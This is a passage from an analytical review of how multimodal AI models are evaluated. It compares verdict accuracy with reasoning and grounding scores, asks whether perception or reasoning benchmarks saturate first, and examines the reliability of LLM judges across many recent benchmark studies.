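The same experts judged the answer and the reasoning, so a right answer may have made them more generous about the steps. The result may also depend on the kind of question. A model is unlikely to arrive at a viscosity of 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds by luck or by eliminating alternatives, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct method. In a multiple-choice or yes-or-no test, a correct answer is weaker evidence, so a reasoning score adds more information.

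### Forged images: the right verdict for the wrong reason

Image forensics is a good place to look for such an effect, because a detector answers only "real" or "fake". *FORGE* (Kundu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that give a verdict on an image and explain it in words. One of its test sets, DD-VQA, contains faces that may have been altered, with labels showing whether the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and skin are authentic.

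For each explanation, GPT-4o listed the regions that the system called manipulated, and the researchers compared the list with the labels. Their region hallucination rate, a grounding score, is the share of explanations in which the system called at least one authentic region manipulated, so lower is better. Three graduate students also rated the explanations for 150 of the images from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them.

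| System | Accuracy of the verdict | Explanations that blame an authentic region | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-TI | 87.5% | 41.2% | 2.94 |
| PaliGemma2, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 28.9% | 3.49 |
| ForgerySleuth | 89.4% | 39.7% | 2.85 |
| FakeShield | 90.9% | 36.4% | 2.96 |
| FORGE | 94.1% | 12.7% | 4.20 |

BLIP-TI, ForgerySleuth and FakeShield are accurate enough to seem useful, but 36% to 41% of their explanations point to an untouched part of the face. Some of these errors come from wrong verdicts, since a system that labels a real photograph fake will usually point to an authentic region, though wrong verdicts cannot account for most of them. FakeShield gets 9% of its verdicts wrong, so if the two rates cover the same images, at least 27% of its explanations combine the right verdict with a wrong region. The minimum is 29% for each of the other two.

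This shows that accuracy can overstate how well a system has located its evidence, but not that the grounding score separates these three systems. They are 3.4 points apart on accuracy and 4.8 points apart on the hallucination rate, and both scores rank them in the same order. After subtracting the wrong verdicts, they are less than 2 points apart, and their human ratings differ by only 0.11 on a five-point scale.

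The fine-tuned PaliGemma2, a Google model that Kundu and colleagues trained on forged images, is a better example. It is 1.2 points less accurate than ForgerySleuth, but it wrongly flags an authentic region 10.8 points less often, and the human raters clearly preferred its explanations. On a second test set, of videos generated entirely by AI, it is less accurate than FakeShield (79.9% against 88.7%) but has a lower hallucination rate (30.1% against 38.6%). An evaluator who looked only at verdicts would choose the other model in both cases, but an investigator who needs to know where to look might choose PaliGemma2.

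PaliGemma2 may have had an advantage because Kundu and colleagues trained it on the same two collections they used for testing, with the same style of annotation. They ran FakeShield and ForgerySleuth with the weights their developers had released. Training data cannot be the whole explanation, since BLIP-TI's developers also trained it on DD-VQA, and it has the worst hallucination rate of the five. PaliGemma2 also does not score best simply by naming fewer regions, because the five systems rank in the same order by the share of individual claims that the labels do not support.

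A reasoning score can clearly separate two models, but their order can depend on what the score measures. BLEU-4, an older measure of how many four-word sequences an explanation shares with a reference, ranks the fine-tuned PaliGemma2 below BLIP-TI, ForgerySleuth and FakeShield. The hallucination rate ranks it above all three.

These systems have similar verdict accuracy, but they are not at a ceiling. The best scores 94%, and the other four score between 87% and 91%. FORGE, the researchers' own system, leads on both accuracy and explanations, so accuracy alone is enough to rank it first, without a grounding score.

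### Scoring a model's most confident responses

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models with similar accuracy on existing benchmarks. They tested nine open models on six sets of questions covering mathematics, science and common sense. They measured accuracy from one response per question, in which the model always picked the most likely next piece of text. To measure reasoning, they sampled 16 responses per question with some randomness, and GPT-4o-mini graded a selection of them from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, logical flow, useful steps and grounding in the question. The reasoning score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

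The filtered version counts only the 10% of responses in which each model is most confident on each benchmark. The researchers estimate confidence by averaging the probabilities that the model gave to the least likely tenth of the tokens in a response. They filter this way because systems that generate several responses often pick the most confident one, so its quality matters most.

The unfiltered reasoning score gave steadier rankings than accuracy. Pathak and colleagues ranked the nine models under four prompting and sampling conditions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, average agreement between the rankings was 0.72 for reasoning and 0.49 for accuracy. In the accuracy rankings, 30% of model pairs changed order between conditions, compared with 20% for reasoning. The reasoning score also varied less from sample to sample, by less than 4 points with 25 questions, compared with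 about 9 for accuracy.

A steady ranking is useful, but it does not show that the score measures reasoning. A ranking by average response length might be steady too. A grade on a scale also tends to fluctuate less than a mark of 0 or 1, whatever it measures. This helps separate models only if the gaps between them do not shrink in proportion, and the better agreement between rankings suggests that they did not.

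The filtered score produced the largest gaps. On MATH 500, DeepSeek-R1's small 7-billion-parameter version and Qwen2.5-Math both had 63.6% accuracy. Their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Across 34 comparisons of models within 5 points of each other on accuracy, the filtered score widened the gap in 28 and made it about six times as large on average.

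That last figure is less impressive than it looks because Pathak and colleagues chose pairs with small accuracy gaps. Almost any other score would show larger gaps on those pairs, even a score unrelated to reasoning. Choosing pairs with similar filtered scores would likewise make the accuracy gaps look large. For example, Qwen2.5-Math and Microsoft's Phi-4 are 0.4 points apart on the filtered score averaged over the six benchmarks but 6.1 points apart on accuracy, which doesn't show that accuracy is the more sensitive test.

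The paper's control experiment gives an idea of the size of this effect. For pairs within 3 points on accuracy, the unfiltered reasoning score made the gaps about 4 times as wide, and the filtered score made them 7.4 times as wide. Filtering therefore widens the gaps more than the choice of pairs alone does. Some of the extra width may still be due to chance, because each filtered score is based on 50 graded responses and can have a standard error of up to 5 points.

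The filtered reasoning score separates Phi-4-Reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, although their average accuracy is almost equal (68.9% and 68.2%). Phi-4-Reasoning scores 69.7 and DeepSeek scores 88.5, even though Phi-4-Reasoning is correct slightly more often in its most confident responses (79.3% against 77.1%). Pathak and colleagues found that many of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident responses contain a short, correct solution followed by repetitive text. The repetition lowers the grade, and because repeated text is easy to predict, it also raises the confidence estimate.

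This is a defect that accuracy does not measure, and it would annoy readers, but it is closer to a failure to stop than to a failure of logic. It also varies by subject. About two-fifths of the 18.8-point gap comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where the scores are 33.4 and 79.2, while on GPQA the two models are less than a point apart.

The nine models' average accuracy ranged from 24.8% for Gemma-7B to 73.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, so none was near the ceiling. The study is therefore evidence that reasoning scores can differ when accuracy is similar, but not that they still distinguish models after accuracy has saturated. In this range, accuracy can still distinguish models if the test is long enough. With 500 questions, two models that both score 63.6% could differ by as much as 6 points in long-run accuracy.

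### Harder questions can separate models too

Changing the questions can also separate models, without anyone having to grade the reasoning. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 problems from biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics olympiads, each of which requires information from several images. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 50.5% correctly. It had scored 75.7% on OlympiadBench, an earlier set in which nearly every problem has a single image.

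The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Both rankings come from marking final answers, and the correlation between them is 0.614, where 1 would mean the same order. Higher difficulty is one possible reason. Another is that OMIBench tests the ability to connect separate images, which OlympiadBench hardly tests, and models may differ in that ability without differing much in others. Models did better when the researchers joined all the images for a problem into one large picture, although the information was the same.

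Chen and colleagues also examined reasoning by having people review the solutions that Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for 100 problems. The reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Gemini gets about half of the problems wrong, and wrong answers usually come with faulty steps, so this figure doesn't show that fluent solutions hide poor reasoning. The researchers would need the error rate for correct answers alone to show that a step score adds information beyond accuracy. They would also need a separate rate for each model to show that the score separates models, because the 46% covers both together.

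They also sorted the models' wrong answers by cause. Of these, 41% were failures of logic, 29% were failures to connect the images, and 13% were misread images. Developers can act on this information, which accuracy alone cannot provide, but it describes the mistakes rather than giving a score on which tied models could differ.

Accuracy on OMIBench can still distinguish better models, so it does not yet need a substitute. On a sample of 52 problems, human experts scored above 80% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48%, which leaves at least 30 points for a better model to gain.

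## Do perception tests saturate before reasoning tests?

OMIBench separates models by requiring more inference. Whether other benchmarks should do the same depends on whether models have more room to improve on inference than on perception. If the best models already answer nearly all questions about what a picture shows correctly, the next test should require more reasoning. If they don't, harder pictures would work just as well. Finding out requires comparing scores on perception questions with scores on reasoning questions, rather than comparing accuracy with reasoning-quality scores.

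### Finding the evidence and using it

Li and colleagues built ViEBench from detailed photographs. It has 100 multiple-choice questions on perception and 100 on reasoning. The table covers the seven models that can zoom in on parts of the image.

| Model | Accuracy, perception | Accuracy, reasoning | Grounding score, perception | Grounding score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 74% | 75% | 68% |
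| DeepEyes | 79% | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 77% | 59% | 65% | 64% |
| Thyme | 77% | 69% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Mini-o3 | 73% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73% | 71% | 69% | 66% |

Every model does worse on the reasoning questions than on the perception questions. The gap between the best and worst model is also wider, at 16 points compared with 8. Li and colleagues point to Mini-o3, whose accuracy drops 15 points while its grounding score stays at 78%. They infer that its perception is stable and that the reasoning questions reveal a weakness that a single overall accuracy figure would hide.

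The spread in scores is weak evidence that perception tests saturate first. If seven equally able models answered 100 questions at about 76% accuracy and their errors were independent, the best and worst would differ by around 12 points by chance, so the 8-point gap on perception is no more than chance would produce. On the reasoning questions, chance would produce a gap of about 13 points. Among the nine models that Li and colleagues tested without a zoom tool, scores vary more on perception (51% to 75%) than on reasoning (49% to 69%). An accuracy of 76% is also some way short of saturation.

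Mini-o3's steady grounding score helps to locate its problem. Based on the four groups into which Li and colleagues sort responses, the model looked in the right place on 75% of both perception and reasoning questions, slightly below the 78% they report as its score. When it looked in the right place, it answered 65 of 75 perception questions correctly but only 47 of 75 reasoning questions. When it looked elsewhere, it answered 8 of 25 perception questions and 11 of 25 reasoning questions correctly. The whole fall in accuracy therefore comes from questions where the model looked in the right place.

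But a model can misread what it has found, as in the bicycle example. In one case from Li and colleagues, Pixel Reasoner zooms in precisely on the right child in a photograph but reports that the child is sitting, when the child is standing. They count this as a failure to turn evidence into a correct chain of reasoning, although misreading a posture is a perception error. Some of Mini-o3's 28 similar failures on reasoning questions may also be perception errors, but nobody has counted how many. Mini-o3's ability to find the evidence is not near a ceiling either, since it misses the right region more than a fifth of the time.

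### Describing a theft and working out that it happened

*EgoSafe* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 staged first-person videos of thefts, fights and similar events, with 11 altered copies of each, some darker, blurrier or shakier. Each clip has four linked questions about what is visible at the start, what then becomes hidden, what someone does while it is hidden, and how the event ends. In one clip, a man drops a water bottle and leans over the victim's bag to apologise while an accomplice takes the wallet. Qwen3-VL described the bag, the wallet and the man leaning over, but concluded that the wallet was still there.

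| System | Similarity to the reference answer | Key visual facts covered | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 81.4 | 66.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.4 | 60.0 | 40.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 29.0 |
| LLaVA-Video | 52.4 | 42.9 | 22.4 |
| VideoLLaMA 3 | 50.2 | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| Human volunteers | 88.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |

GPT-5 and InternVL 3.5 are 4 points apart on similarity and 22 points apart on reasoning. Even if the 3,000 clips carry no more information than the 250 videos they come from, a 22-point gap is about five standard errors. GPT-5 is also within 4 points of people on similarity but 15 points behind them on reasoning, as one would expect if the description test were nearly saturated.

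However, this is the only pair of models that fits the pattern. InternVL 3.5 and Qwen3-VL differ by 11 points on similarity and 13 on reasoning, while MiniCPM-V 4.5 and VideoLLaMA 3 differ by 6 and 4. GPT-5 and InternVL 3.5 already differ by 12 points on the key-facts score, which also measures description. GPT-5 is also the judge for all three scores, so it may favour its own answers. The human volunteers chose from a list of options, while the models wrote free text.

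The three columns are different scores, so the four linked questions come closer to comparing kinds of question. Models do well on the first question, which plainly tests perception, and much worse on the two about hidden events. But some recover on the last, which should need the most inference, and GPT-5 comes near the human level on both the first and the last. Chen and colleagues attribute the recovery to models guessing the outcome without having followed the steps.

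The reasoning score also depends heavily on how clear the picture is. InternVL 3.5 scores 68.0 on the original 4K videos, 56.0 when they are reduced to 1080p and 48.0 when the camera shakes. Chen and colleagues wrote separate questions for each version, which may explain part of the fall, but a shaky camera doesn't require any extra inference. The score evidently measures visual perception to a large degree.

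### Error that larger models do not remove

Another way to compare the two kinds of question is to ask what happens to each as models grow. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models from five series, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They fed in each image at several sizes and fitted this curve to the share of questions that the models got wrong:

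error = e∞ + A / N^α + B / R^β

N is the number of parameters in the model's language component, and R is the number of image tokens that component receives. The second and third terms shrink as N and R grow. The first term, e∞, is the error that would remain if both were unlimited.

The researchers fitted the curve separately for each series and each set of perception or reasoning questions, 40 fits in all. The error that would remain was 1% or less in 72% of the perception fits and 53% of the reasoning fits. It was 20% or more in 20% of the perception fits and 33% of the reasoning fits. It averaged 7.3% for perception and 15.5% for reasoning.

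Zhao and colleagues use "saturation" for the fits where at least 20% of the error remains, because more scale no longer helps. This is closer to what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and nearly the opposite of a benchmark on which the best models score close to perfect. Someone who read only that reasoning "saturates" in 33% of fits and perception in 20% would get the finding backwards.

The results suggest that perception tests reach the ceiling more often than reasoning tests, but they rest on few cases. The percentages work out only if there were 25 perception fits and 15 reasoning fits, or five sets of perception questions and three sets of reasoning questions, each fitted for five series. That gives 18 of 25 perception fits at the ceiling against 8 of 15 reasoning fits. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors even if the fits are treated as independent, and they are not, because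 the same models and questions recur. The median remaining error is 0.001 for both kinds of test, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, and a minority of hard sets accounts for the difference in how often they reach the ceiling.

Even where the remaining error is zero, models may not reach it soon. How quickly they approach it depends on the exponents. For the InternVL models the typical value of α is 0.19, so halving the part of the error that depends on model size would take a model about 38 times larger. For the QwenVL models it is 0.59, and the model would need to be only about three times larger. Zhao and colleagues compare where the error ends up for the two kinds of question, which does not by itself show whether perception saturates first.

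Their results for single questions are more solid. They followed each question through all the sizes of each model series, which gave 19,890 records. In 31% of these, accuracy averaged below 20% across all sizes, and larger models gave the right option hardly any more probability. The share was 42% for reasoning questions and 27% for perception questions, so scale more often fails to help with reasoning, but it also fails to help in more than a quarter of the perception records. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the records in both groups, since blind guessing among four options would score 25%.

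Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini relabel the questions by the skill they need and the type of scene, and inspected the labels themselves. Skill explained 37% of the variation in remaining error, and the type of scene explained 8%. Remaining error was mostly near zero for reading text and identifying objects. The combination with the highest remaining error, at 78%, was reasoning about aerial and satellite images. This supports the idea that perception tests saturate before reasoning tests, at least for those two skills. However, the models were all open ones with 72 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems.

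### Perception questions that the best models miss

The strongest systems are still far from the ceiling on PerceptionBench, a set of 3,000 open-ended questions covering ten skills, such as counting, judging depth and reading text. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 21 September 2026, in which none of the 16 models reached 60%. Three of them were also tested on Ansari and colleagues' corrected version of CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter physics problems.

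| Model | Physics problems, corrected | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 59.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.2% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 56.2% |

All three models score much closer to the ceiling on the physics problems, which few people can solve, than on the perception questions, which need little knowledge. For these models, at least, a demanding reasoning test is closer to saturation than a perception test. The physics problems are given as text, so this comparison is also between text and images, and Epoch AI already considered text-only reasoning tests saturated in May 2026.

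*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that PerceptionBench's developers designed its questions around the ways models had failed on earlier benchmarks. A test made that way will be hard for models whatever its subject.

Su and colleagues' own benchmark has the same property. It contains 2,876 short-answer questions about everyday images, and three people had to answer each question correctly and independently before it was included. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, with a question treated as solved if any of three attempts was right. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In one image, a speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". Four leading models, given three attempts each, all read it as "Grito", Spanish for a shout, the word one would expect there.

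After checking that people could answer the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that models had already saturated. Suppose models correctly answer 90% of a pool of 10,000 everyday perception questions. If the developers delete 7,000 that every model gets right, models answer 2,000 of the remaining 3,000, or 67%. The benchmark is then far from saturated, even though the original pool is close to it. Su and colleagues therefore warn against treating their scores as estimates of how often models make errors in everyday use. Their result shows that people can easily answer many perception questions that the best models cannot, which refutes the claim that models have solved perception, but it does not show how common such questions are.

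Perception tests may be hard partly because the relevant details are small. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to find buttons and other targets in screenshots by zooming in, and never trained it on general questions about pictures. It scored 46.6% on PerceptionBench without zooming and 59.7% with it, level with the best model on the leaderboard, although their judge and settings may differ from the leaderboard's. They then edited the records of its zooming to show the crops at their original size instead of up to four times larger, and had it answer again. It scored 52.2%. Enlarging the crops therefore raised the score by about 7 points, even though it adds no information about the scene. The comparison is a little unfair to the smaller crops, because the model had chosen where to zoom while looking at the larger ones.

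### One wrong fact about an image

Whether a perception test looks saturated also depends on how it is marked. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to describe 1,038 images crowded with detail, such as documents, charts and computer screens. An LLM judge checked each description against a list of about ten facts for that image. About four of the facts are essential, and the rest are details that models often get wrong.

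The essential facts act as a gate. If a description gets any of them wrong, it scores zero for that image. If it gets them all right, its score is the share of the other details that are correct:

score = G × (details correct / details on the list), where G is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise

A screenshot of a sales dashboard might contain four essential facts and six details. A model that gets every essential fact and five of the details right scores 83%. A model that gets all six details right but misses one essential fact scores zero, even though it also got nine of the ten facts right. Wei and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that one invented digit in a financial table makes a description unusable, and that ordinary averages hide such errors.

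Models often identify single facts in an image correctly but are much worse at getting all the essential facts right. Wei and colleagues call this the reliability gap and take it as evidence that models lack consistent perception. Most of the gap could come from multiplying probabilities, as in the earlier ten-step calculation. If errors are independent, a model that gets each fact right 80% of the time gets four out of four right 41% of the time. At 90% per fact the figure is 66%, and at 95% it is 81%. The gap between the two measures therefore narrows from 39 points to 14 as accuracy per fact rises from 80% to 95%. Wei and colleagues saw this narrowing in their results and attributed it to greater consistency in stronger models, but the arithmetic produces it without any change in consistency.

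Seed-2.0-Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has the best score, 70.1%. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 61.6%. If every fact were equally hard and errors were independent, these scores would correspond to getting about 93% and 91% of single facts right. If the same descriptions were marked fact by fact, both models would look close to a ceiling and be hard to tell apart.

Wei and colleagues emphasise the 8-point difference between those two scores. They write that open models often match proprietary ones on reasoning, so perception is now what separates the two groups. If so, reasoning tests would be losing their ability to distinguish the groups before perception tests do. But they measured only perception and took the reasoning results from other developers' reports. The gap also doesn't extend to most proprietary models, since only five of the 14 scored higher than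 Qwen3.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.2%.

The benchmark's construction may have favoured some of the top scorers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 wrote the reference descriptions, the researchers discarded images on which the three could not agree, and Gemini 3 Pro then drafted the checklists. People checked the results. The top four scorers are three Gemini models and a Seed model, all between 68.8% and 70.1%. GPT-5.5's score shows that having a related model among the writers is not enough to score highly, but that relationship may explain part of the 8 points.

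### Reasoning questions that fail on perception

A reasoning question about an image contains perception questions. To compare the two halves of the year in the bicycle chart, a model has to read four bars. If it reads each bar correctly 95% of the time and never makes a mistake in arithmetic, it will read all four correctly 81% of the time. Its accuracy on the reasoning question will then be about 14 points below its accuracy on single bars, even though its reasoning is sound. Models will tend to score higher on perception in any benchmark whose reasoning questions need more readings than its perception questions.

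*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive judgements about images, such as whether something would fit into a space or what a person is likely to do next. Of the models' failures, 53% came from misjudging something visible in the image, 41% from wrong inferences about things not directly visible, and 5% from abstract reasoning. The two most common specific causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the errors are unlikely to be random.

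*Video-Index* (2026) reports something similar for video. It classified the mistakes that one reference model made on 76 benchmarks by cause. Claude Opus 5 proposed the cause of each mistake, and a cause counted only if two separate judgements confirmed it. The most common cause was difficulty telling fine-grained actions apart on 27 benchmarks and difficulty judging spatial relations on 13. Both are mainly difficulties in seeing what happens.

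An AI model did the classifying in *Video-Index*, and the line between perception and reasoning is a matter of choice here too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* counts judging scale and facing direction as perception, and a stricter definition would count some of those failures as reasoning failures. Still, the 5% for abstract reasoning is so low that no plausible definition would make it the main obstacle. On these tests, better perception would raise the reasoning scores more than better logic would.

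### Harder pictures and harder inferences

Difficulty varies widely within perception. *HueManity* hides strings of characters in patterns of coloured dots, like the plates used to test for colour blindness. The best of nine models read 33.6% of the strings in an easy version, which used only digits, and 3% in a hard version that mixed letters and digits. That is a drop of 2.8 logits, although the hard version required no extra inference. By comparison, the seven models that could zoom on ViEBench fell by an average of about 0.5 logits from perception to reasoning questions. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested models on simple shapes, and every model got worse as the problems grew larger.

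A model can do well on one perception skill and poorly on another. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of Su and colleagues' questions about telling similar things apart, but 31.7% of those about counting and locating things. Even small open models were already near the ceiling on POPE, the yes-or-no test that Lan and colleagues used. Reasoning tests also vary. The best models are near the ceiling on EngTrace's engineering problems but still fail about half of OMIBench's olympiad problems.

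Some perception tests are saturated and others have plenty of room, and the same is true of reasoning tests. The difficulty of the questions seems to predict saturation better than whether they test perception or reasoning. A fair comparison needs two sets of equal difficulty, but it is not obvious whether to match difficulty for people or for models. Su and colleagues selected questions that people find easy, but models find some things very hard that people find easy, so matching the sets by human performance would leave them unequal for models. Matching them by model performance would remove the difference the comparison is meant to detect.

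An evaluator could instead vary each kind of difficulty separately on the same images. For example, they could draw the bicycle chart at several sizes, with and without gridlines, and ask questions about it that need one, two or four readings, with and without a calculation at the end. The results would show how much each change lowers each model's accuracy. Kanade and Ganu designed *Do You See Me* partly because earlier perception datasets had no way to grade how hard each sample was to see.

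Making the pictures in a new test harder leaves room for scores to improve without anyone having to grade the reasoning, because a count or a misspelt word has one short correct answer that a program or a simple judge can mark. Whether this makes the test more useful depends on the job. A warehouse that wants its shelves counted should test counting, while a security firm that wants to know whether a theft took place needs questions like the ones about the missing wallet.

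## When a reasoning score separates models, is the difference real?

On EngTrace, the version of milestone coverage that best separated the top models largely measured how closely they followed the reference solution. Other reasoning scores can also separate models for reasons that have little to do with reasoning quality, such as the judge, the design of the test, or a mismatch between what a model writes and how it reaches its answer.

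### Judges that misrate explanations

Most written reasoning is free text, so evaluators usually have an LLM judge mark it. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how far off such judges are when they rate explanations of why an image is real, fake or edited. To get explanations of known quality, they started with a good one for each image, based on human notes if the image was fake or edited, and rated it 5. A model then wrote four worse versions, meant to deserve ratings from 4 down to 1, by adding faults such as missed flaws, invented details or, at the bottom of the scale, a wrong verdict. The researchers kept a version only if another model gave it the intended rating.

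The table shows how some judges did on the test set. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the intended rating, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Judge | Error, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Picks the better of two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.09 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.10 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.19 | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.60 | 74.8% |
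| DeepfakeJudge-7B | 0.61 | 96.2% |

If all five ratings were equally common, giving every explanation a 3 would produce an error of 1.41, which is lower than the smallest judge's error. The larger judges were typically off by about a point, but they were good at choosing the better of two explanations. GPT-4o mini may have had an advantage in the ratings because it had turned the human notes into the top-rated explanations. The researchers trained DeepfakeJudge-7B on explanations made in the same way as the test set.

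Two experts also rated 100 of the explanations, and their ratings differed by 0.62 on the same measure, so some of the error reflects normal disagreement between experts about quality. Where both experts gave the same rating, GPT-4o mini was off by 0.81 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.11.

Errors of this size do not necessarily change how models rank. A random error of one point per explanation would shrink to about 0.03 points in an average over 1,000 explanations. A judge that scored every model one point too high would also leave the order unchanged. But a judge biased towards one model's way of writing could change the order. The test set cannot reveal such a bias, because all its explanations came from the same process rather than from competing models.

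Kuckreja and colleagues also used a smaller version of their judge to rank 16 systems. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest reasoning score, 3.59, and the highest accuracy at telling real images from fake ones, 74.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that good detection and faithful explanation go together. But in the judge's training data, wrong verdicts appeared only among the low-rated explanations, so the judge probably learned to give explanations with wrong verdicts lower scores. If so, the reasoning score partly measures accuracy.

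Published figures for agreement between judges and people can also overstate how reliable the judges are. If a judge and a person each approved 80% of responses at random, they would agree on 68% of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that, for each, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Many judges that gave the same verdict when asked again were consistently biased by the order of the responses. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. None of the 21 showed much preference for longer answers, which eases an older worry about judges.

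A judge forced to pick a winner must choose one response even when it would rate both the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had two OpenAI models judge identical responses 50 times per question, warns that forcing this choice can overstate the evidence for a difference.

Even so, judges often rank models more reliably than they rate single responses. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Hypothesis-Driven Experiment Planning in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the average scores of two LLM judges with those of two chemistry researchers. On one part of the reasoning, predicting an experiment's results, the judges' ranking of ten models had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with the researchers' rankings. Agreement with one of the paper's own authors on single responses was only 0.675. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which scores answers, not reasoning, found that replacing the judge changed the models' absolute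 scores more than their main ranking.

How much a ranking changes with a different judge seems to depend on what the judge has to decide. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a second judge re-marked 480 pieces of reasoning. The two judges' rankings of the models agreed most on Reddit tasks, where the judge mostly had to check whether the reasoning cited one decisive fact. They agreed less on shopping tasks, which involve trade-offs such as whether to refund a customer or keep monitoring the case. The reported agreement is somewhat generous, because the researchers ran the comparison twice and reported the higher result for each type of task. When scoring requires weighing trade-offs, changing the judge can matter as much as changing the model. On the open-ended video answers described earlier, for example, two judges differed by up to 11.9 points.

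### Ignoring an image or missing a change in it

A judge that scores reasoning about an image should use the image. Evaluators sometimes test this by editing the image. Suppose a response gives a bicycle shop's summer sales as 60 bicycles, when the chart shows 70. The evaluator redraws the summer bar at 60 and leaves the response unchanged. The claim is now true, so a judge that uses the chart should change its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may be ignoring the image.

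Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, explain why that does not follow. The judge may have looked at the chart and failed to notice that the bar had moved. They call this the perceptibility confound, and they measure it by giving each judge two tests. The first produces an edit score:

edit score = share of verdicts that change when an edit makes the claim true − share that change when the image is merely re-encoded

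The second test uses the unedited image. The judge rates a correct response and a copy with one false claim about the image, and it counts as detecting the error if it rates the correct response higher. The wording of the false claim doesn't reveal that it is false, so a judge that could not see the image would succeed at most half the time.

Khanbayov and Kurban gave both tests to nine judges on four sets of questions. These are the averages for four of the judges.

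| Judge | Edit score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL are equally good at spotting a false claim about an unedited image, although an evaluator with only the edit scores would conclude that InternVL3 pays much less attention to images. Across the two larger question sets, every judge's detection rate was higher than its edit score, by 0.32 on average. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, the edit score was below 0.20 although the judge detected errors more than half the time. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on a set of 22 science questions, where it detected every planted error and had an edit score of zero.

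The judge may have noticed the edits in that case, though. When Khanbayov and Kurban checked the science questions more directly, they found that a judge's rating could change after an edit without crossing the threshold for a different verdict. The low edit score would still be a false alarm, but it would come from how the evaluator converted ratings into verdicts.

Khanbayov and Kurban also do not distinguish a judge that never saw the edit from one that saw it but relied on its expectations instead. The second would be a real fault. If visibility were the main problem, judges should notice large edits more often than small ones. When the researchers varied how far a bar moved, three of four judges showed no such pattern and the fourth showed a very slight one. Their experiments therefore show that a low edit score does not prove that a judge ignores images, but they do not explain why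 the score is low.

It is also unclear whether either test identifies the better judge. When judges had to choose among several answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, while VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to grade reasoning steps, did so 42% of the time. Yet VisualPRM-8B had a much higher edit score (0.57 against 0.20) and a higher detection rate (0.85 against 0.50).

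The same doubt applies when researchers edit images to test whether models, and not only judges, use them. LLaVA-1.5 still reported objects that Lan and colleagues had replaced, but it may sometimes have processed the replacement without identifying it.

### Grounding questions that need no image

A model can also get a high grounding score by working out where the evidence belongs without seeing it. *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,341 short questions from 986 physics problems, most of them with a marked label in the text or diagram. For example, a diagram might show the letter T beside a cable that supports a rod, and the model has to say whether T belongs to the cable, the rod or the block hanging from it. The grounding score is the share of labels that the model assigns to the right object, weighted so that problems with many questions do not dominate.

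Liang and colleagues then removed the images and, separately, changed the order of the candidate objects.

| Model | Grounding score with the image | Without the image | With candidates reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.7% | 76.9% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.1% | 63.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.9% | 75.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.3% | 59.8% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
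| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.2% | 38.8% | 41.9% |
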